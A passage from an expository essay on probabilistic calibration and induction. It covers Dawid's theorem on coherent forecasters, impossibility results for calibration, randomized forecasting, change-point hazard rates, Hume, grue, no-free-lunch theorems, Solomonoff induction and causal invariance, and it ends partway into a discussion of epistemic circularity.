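The proof starts from the error in each forecast, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the stated probability. If she says 30%, she gives a 30% chance to an error of +0.7 and a 70% chance to an error of −0.3, so her expected error is zero. This is true every day, whatever has happened so far, because her forecast is her expectation of the outcome given everything she knows. The running total of these errors is therefore a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Picking test days in advance is like picking which fair bets to make, so the expected total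 error on those days is still zero.

The gambler's winnings can drift far from zero, but they tend to grow more slowly than the number of bets. By the forecaster's own probabilities, her average error over n test days has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. To prove that the average error goes to zero with probability 1, Dawid divides the error on the nth test day by n and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A standard martingale theorem then implies that the sum converges to a finite value with probability 1, and whenever it does, the average error goes to zero.

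### Why her certainty carries no information

This proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose one forecaster thinks each day has an independent 90% chance of rain, and another thinks the chance is 10%. Both are coherent, and each is certain of being calibrated, but at most one can be right.

Forecasters who learn from experience can make the same mistake. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster believes that it rains each day with the same unknown chance, independently of other days, and she initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After n days, r of them wet, her forecast probability of rain is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains on half of all days, her forecasts approach 50%, and she looks calibrated.

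But suppose it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet day and 20% of those that follow a dry one. She still says about 50% on days after rain, though it rains on 80% of them. She gave this pattern probability zero at the start and will never raise it, because her model treats the days as independent.

Her certainty would have been justified if her model had been right. Dawid shows that, under weak conditions, a forecaster becomes calibrated if the world follows one of the possibilities to which her model gives some weight. These possibilities can include changes in the environment. But forecasters with wrong models are just as certain, so certainty is not evidence that a model is right.

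### A bad record that she must treat as chance

Each day, a forecaster in Denver names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 80 times. Each time, she knew her record so far and still thought the chance was 50%. In her view, the 100 results are therefore like tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of 80 or more is about 1 in 1.8 billion. An outsider would conclude that her figures are too low, but she must conclude that she has been extraordinarily unlucky and that her next figure has a 50% chance of being too low.

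Dawid argues that it would be incoherent for her to treat her "50%" as 80% from now on, because she would be giving one event two probabilities. New evidence could justify changing her probability, but her record isn't new evidence, since she had already seen it when she arrived at 50%.

The paradox depends on daily feedback. Suppose instead that she gives median estimates for 100 quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and learns no answers until the end. She suspects that she has a bias but doesn't know its direction, so she thinks it equally likely that 80% or 20% of the true values will exceed her estimates. Each estimate then has a 50% chance of being too low, as a median should, yet she is sure that the set will be miscalibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent forecaster who learns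 every earlier outcome always expects to be calibrated, while one without feedback expects this for a set of exchangeable events only if she considers them independent.

With daily feedback, a forecaster who suspected such a bias would start to adjust her figures within a week or two. So a coherent forecaster can learn from her errors, but only in ways her original distribution allows. A record of 80 out of 100 strongly suggests that the distribution didn't allow enough, and she has no coherent way to extend it.

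Many Bayesians follow what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which is never to give probability zero to something possible. The rule needs exceptions for events like a dart hitting one exact point on a board, which has infinitely many points. But a coherent forecaster with feedback must also give probability zero to long-run miscalibration, even though miscalibration is common. Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence that the theory of coherence applies everywhere.

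He proposes that people treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would an outside system, such as a computer program for medical diagnosis. A hospital uses such a program while it seems to work, and modifies or replaces it when its predictions clearly conflict with patients' outcomes. In the same way, a forecaster should decide in advance on a test of her calibration, and revise or replace her distribution if she gets a result that had almost no probability under it.

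Dawid admits that this is incoherent and is not guaranteed to improve calibration. He also knows of no clear principle for deciding how improbable a record must be before the forecaster gives up her distribution. Still, a sensible lender would do the same if his model kept failing after a crash.

### What coherence demands

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepts the theorem but not the conclusion Dawid draws from it. He argues that coherence only requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, though Kadane would expect her to be wrong within days. Bad forecasts from a coherent forecaster are therefore no objection to coherence.

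Kadane also stresses that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has anticipated everything she could ever learn, including new meteorological theories, has decided how each would change her forecasts, and never forgets anything relevant. He considers it reasonable for her to believe that, in the infinitely distant future, she will have learned everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. No finite record can prove her wrong, because any finite record is compatible with perfect calibration in the limit. She has also decided in advance how to respond to any record she might see, so Kadane asks why she should change anything when one arrives.

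This is a good defense of the ideal forecaster, but nobody is one, and Kadane says the task is beyond human ability. When a real forecaster gets 80 out of 100, the most likely explanation is that she left something out of her model. It is reasonable for her to add it now, because she could never have completed the model in advance.

However, the way she makes the correction matters. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, consider a person who replaces each stated probability with one that depends only on the original number. Suppose the events she calls 20% likely happen 10% of the time, so she changes every 20% to 10%. If she had given each of five election candidates a 20% chance of winning, she now gives each a 10% chance. The total is 50%, although one of the candidates must win.

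Kadane and Fischhoff prove that such a correction must leave every probability unchanged if the probabilities are coherent before and after it and the person can divide the possibilities finely enough. The proof doesn't rule out corrections that depend on the event. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower its chance from 80% to 70% and raise the chance of no rain from 20% to 30%. Temperature scaling also avoids the problem, because it adjusts the probabilities of all possible answers to a question together, so they still add up to 100%.

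### Every forecaster has a bad sequence

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution would be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would be. In his proof, the chance of rain each day depends on the forecast but never equals it.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler version. For any fixed forecasting method, an opponent who controls the weather could make it snow if and only if the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The forecasts below 50% would all be too low and the rest would all be too high, so the errors within each group couldn't cancel.

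This is what happens to the forecaster who uses the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2), with snow in place of rain:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Snow | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

It snows every other day. This pattern is easy to predict, but this forecaster will never predict it. She would still seem calibrated to a tester who looked at all the days together, because her forecasts approach 50% and it snows half the time.

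The proof doesn't require a real opponent. Since the method is fixed, its bad sequence is a fixed list of days with and without snow, which the weather could follow by coincidence. Another forecaster who expected the weather to alternate would predict this sequence perfectly, but the opponent could construct a different bad sequence for her.

### What it means for failure to be typical

The statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences. He also showed that some sequences defeat every method a computer could carry out, and that there are uncountably many of these. Dawid replied that such sequences must still be rare in some sense, because any Bayesian forecaster whose method is computable gives them a total probability of zero.

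Belot answers with a different notion of size, taken from topology, which he explains with the Banach–Mazur game. Two players take turns extending a weather record by any finite number of days. The first player, the helper, wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting infinite sequence, and the second, the spoiler, wants her to be miscalibrated. If the spoiler can always win, mathematicians call the set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated meagre and her failure typical.

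The spoiler can always win. Suppose that after 1,000 days the helper has brought the average error to zero, both for forecasts below 50% and for the rest. The spoiler then makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Each new forecast is wrong by at least 50 points, so once the number of days in either group has doubled, the average error in that group is at least 25 points. This takes at most another 1,000 days. The helper can bring the averages back to zero, but the spoiler can do the same thing again on every turn, so the average error never settles at zero.

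Belot's result implies that any record, however good, has a continuation that would ruin the forecaster's calibration. It does not imply that such a continuation is probable, because "typical" in this sense does not mean likely or frequent. Belot still sees a problem for the view that rationality requires coherent probabilities. On that view, a rational person would have to be certain of success at a task on which she knows failure is typical, which seems arrogant. He does not extend this criticism to statisticians who use Bayesian methods only as practical tools.

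### Objections to the topological standard

Belot makes a similar charge against Bayesian learning in a companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride). Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that by his standard almost every ordinary probability model is arrogant. Someone who believes that a coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will approach 50%. But a spoiler could prevent this by adding ever longer runs of heads and tails on alternate turns. The sequences in which the share of heads settles at 50% are therefore meagre, so by Belot's standard it is arrogant to believe that a coin is fair.

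A stricter standard would require giving every meagre set probability zero. In a typical sequence, the share of heads swings forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100%. A forecaster who met the standard would have to be certain of these swings, whatever evidence she saw. Cisewski and colleagues infer both standards from Belot's examples, since he doesn't state them explicitly.

Their objection is a strong reason not to use topology to decide what a forecaster should take seriously. But it doesn't affect Dawid's theorem or Oakes's proof, so a coherent forecaster's certainty about her own calibration is still no evidence that she is calibrated.

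Cisewski and colleagues suggest judging modesty by whether people can use shared evidence to resolve their disagreements. They rely on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two coherent forecasters agree on which events have probability zero, both are certain that their probabilities for all events will converge as they see the same outcomes. By this standard, a man who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon is immodest, because ordinary evidence could bring him into agreement only with people who share his pessimism.

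Forecasters who disagree about what is impossible can still satisfy the theorem's condition if each gives the others' distributions some weight, even 1%. This would help a forecaster who fears an abrupt change, because future outcomes could then shift her towards a model that predicted it. But the forecasters can all be wrong if they have all left out the same possibility.

The philosopher Adam Elga defended Bayesians in another way, by dropping the assumption of countable additivity. Under that assumption, an event that has probability zero of happening on every day has probability zero of ever happening. In Cisewski and colleagues' reconstruction of Elga's example, a coin changes its bias on an unknown day. The forecaster is certain that the change will come but gives each day probability zero. However long she has watched the coin, she is certain that the change is still to come.

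Elga argues that the Bayesian can be modest about whether she will identify the coin's long-run bias. Cisewski and colleagues reply that she remains certain at every stage that she will succeed. They also call her closed-minded, because no sequence of tosses could convince her that the change has already happened.

### Weatherson's imprecise probabilities

In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) accepts Belot's criticism but thinks it applies only to people with precise probabilities. In his view, a person's beliefs can correspond to a set of probability distributions. That person is more than 50% confident of something only if every distribution in the set gives it a probability above 50%.

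In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot considers a forecaster who watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and assigns a probability to its being periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. She succeeds if her probability ends up on the correct side of 50% and stays there. She should be open-minded, so that whatever she has seen, some further data would put her probability above 50% and other data would put it below. She should also be modest, giving her own success a probability below 1. Belot proved that no forecaster with a single, countably additive distribution can be both.

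A forecaster who uses a set of distributions can fail to become confident of the truth even when each distribution in the set eventually would. Suppose each distribution gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to periodic sequences, and every digit turns out to be 0. If a distribution's periodic half gave this sequence a one-in-a-million chance, the distribution will favor "periodic" by the 20th zero at the latest, because a fair coin has slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing 20 zeros in a row. If the periodic half gave it a one-in-a-trillion chance, the distribution may need 40 zeros. If the set contains distributions with ever smaller chances, each one eventually favors "periodic", but after any number of zeros, some still don't. The forecaster therefore never becomes confident that the sequence is periodic.

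Weatherson then constructs a more complicated set of distributions that is both open-minded and modest. Every distribution in it gives the forecaster at least a 50% chance of failure. He concedes that nobody could rationally hold these beliefs; the example proves only that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible. The modesty is lost if the data begin with a block that occurs twice and starts a third time, because the set then shrinks to a single distribution that assigns success probability 1. Weatherson sketches a way to fix this.

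He shows that a Bayesian with imprecise probabilities can doubt herself. But his construction concerns periodic sequences, and a lender can't use it to work out how much to doubt their own model after a banking collapse.

### Roush's rule for correcting oneself

Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, argues that people can rationally correct their confidence when they learn that they are unreliable. Imagine a witness who is 95% confident that John committed a murder she saw. She then learns that witnesses with 95% confidence are right only, say, 70% of the time, and has no reason to think she is an exception. Under Roush's rule, her confidence should fall to 70%. In symbols:

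P(q, given that P(q) = n and PR(q given P(q) = n) = z) = z

Here q is the claim that John did it, P is the witness's probability, and PR is the objective probability, which represents her reliability. Her confidence n is 95%, and z is 70%. Roush derives the rule from the Principal Principle, which requires a person's confidence in a claim to match what she believes is its objective probability. An underconfident witness should use the same rule to raise her confidence.

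*Bayesian Recalibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability. If the witness thinks it 80% likely that the correct figure is 70% and 20% likely that it is 90%, the weighted average is 74%.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush explains how this avoids the incoherence that Dawid found. The framework uses one function for a person's beliefs and another for how those beliefs relate to the world. The laws of probability alone don't require the two to match, so the witness can consistently believe that when she is 95% confident, she is right only 70% of the time. This works only if the witness lacks perfect knowledge of her own probabilities. Roush considers that no great loss, because what a person believes is an empirical fact like any other. She acknowledges that the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Teddy Seidenfeld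 believe she is incoherent.

Even if Roush is right, the witness's situation differs from that of Dawid's forecaster. The witness has learned something she hadn't taken into account when she arrived at 95%, whereas the forecaster has already taken her whole record into account, so by her own standards she has nothing left to correct. Real people are usually more like the witness, because they rarely work out everything their past errors imply.

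Self-correction could go on forever, since the witness could next ask how reliable she is at 70%. Roush answers that each further correction needs its own evidence. For the next one, the witness would need a record of cases in which she started at 95% and corrected herself to 70%. Hardly anyone has such a record, so she should usually stop after one correction.

Roush notes that the rule helps only people whose beliefs about their own reliability are sound. After an abrupt change, it can therefore fail in the same way as a temperature fitted to old cases.

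### Calibration by randomizing

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found a way to defeat the opponent who controls the weather. The forecaster draws each forecast at random, and the opponent has to choose the weather before he sees the draw. He can know her method, her record and the probability of each possible forecast, but he can't make it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, because he doesn't know which forecast she will draw.

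Suppose she tosses a coin each day to decide between 49% and 51%. Whatever the opponent does, each forecast falls on a random half of the days, so it will snow about equally often under both. If it snows on half of all days, both forecasts are off by about one point. If it snows more often, she must move to higher forecasts, and the opponent may try to anticipate the move. The full method therefore uses her record to choose both the possible forecasts and their probabilities.

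Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, use game theory to prove that such a method exists. They fix the number of days and limit the forecaster to a finite list of forecasts, such as whole percentages. If the opponent had to announce his plan first, including any randomness in it, the forecaster could calculate the chance of snow each day and round it to the nearest forecast on her list. Over enough days, she would almost certainly be well calibrated. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter which side announces its plan first in a finite game where both sides can randomize and one side's gain is the other's loss. So she must have a random plan that works just as well when the opponent knows it in advance.

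The method fails if the forecast she draws can affect the outcome. If a regulator publishes a high probability that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money in response. Randomizing doesn't help in this case, because the depositors see the drawn forecast before they act.

Randomizing does not let the forecaster check her calibration on her own, because she needs the outcome of each forecast to choose the next ones. It can also take a long time to work. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the calibration error under several published strategies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts. They prove that this is the best possible rate in general, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many forecasts.

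Even then, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Suppose a forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated for 10,000 days. The environment then changes, and her forecasts are 40 percentage points too low for the next 100 days. This adds at most about 0.4 points to her overall calibration error, although her forecasts were nearly useless when people may have needed them most. Adaptive methods that give more weight to recent outcomes can respond faster.

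The forecaster also needs no knowledge of the weather, and neither does someone who gives the long-run rate of snow every day. If snowy and snowless days alternate, testers can catch a person who always says 50% by looking separately at the days after snow, but more demanding tests don't solve the problem in general. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and very probably pass anyone who uses the true probabilities, whatever those are. For every such test, someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass with the same high probability by randomizing in the right way.

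The numbers a randomizing forecaster announces aren't her beliefs, since she may say 51% instead of 49% only because a coin came up heads. Her good record therefore doesn't show that she has a coherent view of the weather, let alone a correct one. Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee that her forecasts will match what has happened when she looks back from some distant date. It doesn't guarantee that her forecast for tomorrow fits what will happen.

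## Building the possibility of change into the predictor

A forecaster can assign some probability to her environment having already changed, or changing tonight, and let this affect every forecast she makes. This is the strongest objection to the pessimistic results. The impossibility theorems show that she can't rule out a change without seeing outcomes, but she may not need to if her probabilities already allow for one. If changes happen about as often as she expects, and have roughly the effects she expects, she will be calibrated over periods with and without change taken together. A coherent forecaster will be certain that she will be calibrated in this sense even if her expectations about change are wrong, so the objection depends on how she could get them right.

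### Change-point models

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a standard method for forecasting in an environment that may change abruptly. The method treats the data as a series of stretches, within each of which every outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution. At a change point, a new distribution takes over, and the old one gives no information about it. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Fearnhead and Liu developed the same method independently.

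The user must supply a hazard rate, which is the chance that the current stretch ends today if it has lasted until now. A constant hazard of 1/λ means that changes come every λ days on average, and that the chance of a change doesn't depend on how long the current stretch has lasted. The user must also supply a distribution over what might follow a change, such as one that treats every success rate as equally likely.

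The forecaster doesn't know when the last change happened, so she keeps a probability for each possible run length, the number of days since then. Every day she does the following:

1. She makes a separate forecast for each run length, using only the data since that supposed change, and averages them according to how probable each run length is.
2. When the outcome arrives, she multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that its forecast gave to that outcome.
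3. She moves a share of each result, equal to the hazard, to a run length of zero, and adds a day to the run length of the rest.
4. She rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

After some surprising outcomes, short run lengths become more probable. Forecasts based on short runs use little data, so they are less confident. Adams and MacKay saw this in measurements of the rock around a well during drilling, where the model's error bars widened just after each abrupt change in the readings. They also tried the method on three years of daily stock returns and a century of fatal coal mine explosions. They chose the hazard themselves, at one change per 250 measurements for the well, 250 trading days for the stock returns and 1,000 weeks for the explosions.

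### What a wrong hazard costs

Suppose a forecaster's daily predictions come true 90% of the time. She thinks that a change in the environment would lower this to 50%, and that the chance of a change is 0.001 per day. Her estimate of her accuracy on the first day is 0.999 × 90% + 0.001 × 50% = 89.96%. Allowing for change has lowered the estimate by 0.04 percentage points, so if the change comes that day, the estimate is still about 40 points too high.

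She benefits only after she sees outcomes. The chance of a failure is 50% if the environment has changed and 10% if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 5. The odds start at about 1 to 999, and five failures in a row raise them to about 3 to 1. With a hazard of one in a million, a change becomes more likely than not only after nine failures in a row. The table shows her forecast for the next day, including the small chance of a change overnight.

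| Failures in a row | Hazard of 0.001 | Hazard of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 58.1% | 89.8% |
| 7 | 50.4% | 86.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 76.9% |
| 9 | 50.0% | 61.6% |

Detection usually takes longer than this, because half of her predictions still come true after the change, and each success multiplies the odds by 5/9. A success and a failure together multiply them by 25/9. At that rate, she needs about two weeks to detect the change with the higher hazard and about four weeks with the lower one. Setting the hazard too low by a factor of 1,000 therefore delays detection by about two weeks.

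A theorem in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why allowing for change adds so little loss. Loss here is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. A 90% forecast that fails gives a loss of 3.3 bits. If a Bayesian initially gives a hypothesis a weight of w, her total loss can never exceed the loss from using that hypothesis alone by more than log₂(1/w) bits, whatever happens. That limit is about 10 bits over all time for a weight of one in a thousand and about 20 for one in a million, but there is no limit for a weight of zero.

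### What the old data cannot test

The forecaster does much worse if she is wrong about what follows a change. Suppose her success rate falls to 80% instead of the 50% she expects. In a typical ten days, she has eight successes and two failures, which multiply her odds that a change has happened by (5/9)⁸ × 5², or about 0.23. The odds fall even though the change is real, because a success rate of 80% looks more like 90% than like 50%, so she will mostly keep forecasting close to 90%. If her success rate falls to 10%, she soon notices the change, but her forecasts then settle at 50%, which is 40 points too high.

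She could avoid both errors by treating every success rate after a change as equally likely. She would then learn the new rate in either case, although she would need months to notice a fall to 80%. But she would still assume that outcomes after the change are independent and have a fixed success rate, so she would miss any pattern in their order, as Dawid's rain forecaster would.

Data from a period without a change can't help her choose between these assumptions. A thousand days without a change are equally probable whatever a change would have led to, so conditioning on them does not alter her beliefs about what would follow one. Records of earlier changes help only if the next change resembles them.

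She can learn something about the hazard, but not much. After 1,000 quiet days, Laplace's rule of succession, the formula that the rain forecaster used, puts the chance of a change at (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or 1 in 1,002. Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction* that the rule suits draws from an urn with a fixed but unknown share of white balls, and that it is unclear how far the rest of the world resembles an urn. Even if changes come at a fixed rate, a hazard of 0.003 would leave 1,000 days quiet about 5% of the time. If the rate itself can change, the quiet days may belong to a period that has ended. The forecaster could add a second hazard for changes in the first, but she would have to estimate that too. *BLAST* (2025), which adapts the method to images, recommends basing the hazard on knowledge of how changes arise, and suggests a constant only when that knowledge is missing.

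The method also needs a steady supply of outcomes. A lender with a hazard of 0.001 might approve 10,000 loans, each with an 89.96% chance of repayment, before seeing a single default. Because all the loans share one environment, his model implies about 9,000 repayments, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of only about 5,000. If he treated the loans as independent, he would expect very close to 8,996 repayments and miss this danger, which hardly affects the forecast for any one loan.

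### Hume's problem and "grue"

Justifying these assumptions is a version of the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in 1739. People expect bread to nourish them because it always has. Hume observed that this inference assumes unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and asked what could justify that assumption. Pure reasoning can't, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Arguing from experience that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far assumes the point at issue. (Some philosophers think such a circular argument can still provide some support.) Hume concluded that people make these inferences from habit rather than reason.

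Probability theory gives Hume's assumption a precise form without justifying it. Henderson describes exchangeability, the condition that the order of cases does not affect their joint probability, as a natural way to formalize the idea that the future resembles the past. A change-point model weakens this condition by allowing the distribution to change, but it still assumes that the hazard and the range of distributions that could follow a change remain the same.

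In the twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem more precise by inventing the word "grue." An object is grue if someone observes it before a chosen future date, such as January 1, 2030, and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds first examined from that date on.

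Seeing more emeralds before 2030 doesn't help a Bayesian decide between these hypotheses. Both give every observation before then a probability of 1, so the odds between them don't change. If she starts out thinking that "green" is a thousand times as likely as "grue", she will still think so after a million emeralds.

A change-point model includes a hypothesis like "grue" for every possible date, such as "90% of loans are repaid until March 1, and 50% after that". A day without a change rules out the hypothesis for that day but leaves all the later ones. The hazard determines how much weight those later hypotheses get. The data so far can't distinguish a model in which changes continue at the old rate from one in which they become common next month.

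Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words people start with, so the date alone is not a good reason to reject "grue". People who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things observed before 2030 that are blue and to all others that are green, would have to define "green" as grue before 2030 and bleen after it. Goodman preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. The philosopher John Foster, whom Henderson quotes, argues that a law limited to one period is more mysterious than one that always holds. His argument is more convincing for emeralds than for loans, because tax rules and lending policies begin and end on particular dates.

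### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved results that seem to extend Hume's skepticism to every learning algorithm. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table compares two methods that both guess T on the first day. After that, one guesses that each day will be like the day before, and the other guesses that it will differ.

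| Number of errors | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both methods make no errors in one history, one error in each of three histories, two errors in each of another three, and three errors in the remaining one. The same is true of all 128 possible methods, so every method is wrong half the time on average over the eight histories. Wolpert proved similar results for classifiers tested on inputs that were not in their training data, and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

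The usual reply is that this average also depends on an assumption. Treating all histories as equally likely means assuming that a fair coin decides whether each morning's oatmeal is tasty. Even after 1,000 tasty breakfasts, the chance that the next one will be tasty is still 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who describe such a universe as one "in which learning is impossible". It is therefore no surprise that every method does equally badly there. Wolpert responded that anyone who favors an algorithm has to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no good reason to average over environments in this way either.

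They accept a weaker conclusion that doesn't require averaging. For any method that uses only data, there is an environment in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method is therefore unavoidably biased towards some environments.

Users still don't have to justify a general principle that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober accuses Hume of confusing the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. A lender needs to assume only something like "income affects repayment this year as it did last year". He can look into that, for instance by finding out whether local employers are planning layoffs. His investigation will depend on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this could go on forever. But many standard algorithms take the user's assumptions as an explicit input,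 and mathematicians can prove that these algorithms do well if the assumptions are true.

### Simplicity

One popular assumption is that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general version in 1964. In outline, it treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates outcomes and gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. A program for "green until 2030, then blue" has to store a date and a second color. If storing them takes 30 extra bits, the hypothesis starts with about a billionth of the weight of "green".

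A prior probability of one in a billion is still above zero, so the limit on log loss applies. If a program of n bits correctly describes the environment, including any abrupt changes, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most about n bits higher than that of someone who used the program from the start. Its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

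Nobody knows whether every real environment is of this kind, and no computer can run the predictor exactly. Sterkenburg explains that the second limit is unavoidable, because a computer could generate a sequence on which any given computable method fails, and the predictor would have to succeed on that sequence too. Practical approximations therefore lose the guarantee.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" built in, "all emeralds are green" would need the longer program. Switching between two languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as data accumulate. But Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, the choice of language can make an arbitrarily large difference. He also argues that the predictor converges because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, not because it favors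 simple ones, so other weights would work too. For the same reason, a hazard of one in a million does almost as well in the long run as one in a thousand.

A bias toward simplicity may even lead to predictors that break easily. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions with short descriptions. If trained networks keep this tendency, they could be more likely to make the error at the X-ray hospital, where "look for the mark" was a much simpler rule than any description of pneumonia.

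### Causes

Knowing the causes makes it possible to identify more specifically which relationships will survive a change. A farmer might predict the size of the region's wheat harvest from rainfall and the price of wheat. Rain affects the harvest, and the harvest affects the price. If the government fixes the price, it no longer helps predict the harvest, but rainfall still does because wheat still needs rain to grow.

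In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. Under this assumption, if dry years become more common, we have no reason to expect a given amount of rain to produce a different harvest. Predictions from effect to cause are less stable, as in the flu outbreak, where the same symptoms came to mean a higher chance of flu. Even when predicting from cause to effect, a model fitted mostly to wet years may be inaccurate for dry ones.

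Real predictors often combine an outcome's causes, its effects and variables merely correlated with it. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) therefore assumes that only some of a predictor's inputs keep a stable relationship with the outcome. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) shows which inputs these could be. The probability of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when something alters those causes or other variables. The result requires that nothing interferes with the outcome directly or through a hidden common cause. A new wheat disease would violate this condition, and the farmer's rainfall model would fail too.

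Peters and colleagues use the same idea to look for causes. They compare data from several environments and reject any set of variables whose relationship with the outcome differs from one environment to another. But a relationship that has held in every environment so far could still change in the next one. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that any prediction about a changed world has to assume that some underlying rules stay the same.

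There is also a theoretical argument that predictors need causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that can adapt robustly to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. It could have learned this model through ordinary training, without anyone designing it to reason about causes.

In practice, however, restricting a predictor to causes can make it less accurate. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, predictors that used all the available features were more accurate than those that used only causal ones, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain. Special methods for causal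 learning did no better than ordinary predictors trained on the causal features.

These results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees stability only if the model includes all the direct causes and nothing disturbs the outcome directly. The price of wheat is useful evidence about the harvest in any region where the government doesn't interfere with it. A predictor that ignores the price loses accuracy in those regions to stay reliable in the few where the government does interfere. The tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show which predictors stayed better calibrated.

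Causal knowledge can also help a forecaster set the hazard. A lender who understands how bank failures lead to job losses, and job losses to defaults, has reason to raise his hazard as soon as a bank collapses. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the collapse has reduced repayment from 90% to 50%, his forecast falls to 70% before anyone has defaulted. With a constant hazard of 0.001, it would have been 89.96%. But he bases both the chance of a drop and its size on what he knows about earlier crises, and this one may be different.

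## Checking a source of belief by relying on it

A lender who expects more defaults after a bank collapse is trusting his own judgment about how crises affect borrowers. If asked why he trusts it, he will probably say that it has been right before. That is a good reason if he compared his judgments with what borrowers later did, but not if he only reread the old applications, reached the same conclusions, and counted each one as a success.

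Philosophers call this kind of support epistemically circular. They have studied it mostly for the senses, memory and reasoning, where it is hard to see what else a person could rely on.

### The track-record argument

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter. The simplest way is to collect a track record:

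1. On Monday she judged by looking that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was.
2. On Tuesday she judged by looking that there was a tree in front of her, and there was.
3. She checked many more judgments like these, and 97% of them were right.
4. Therefore, her eyesight is reliable.

The problem is the words "and there was". To find out whether there was a goldfinch, she has to look again or ask someone else to look. A camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph.

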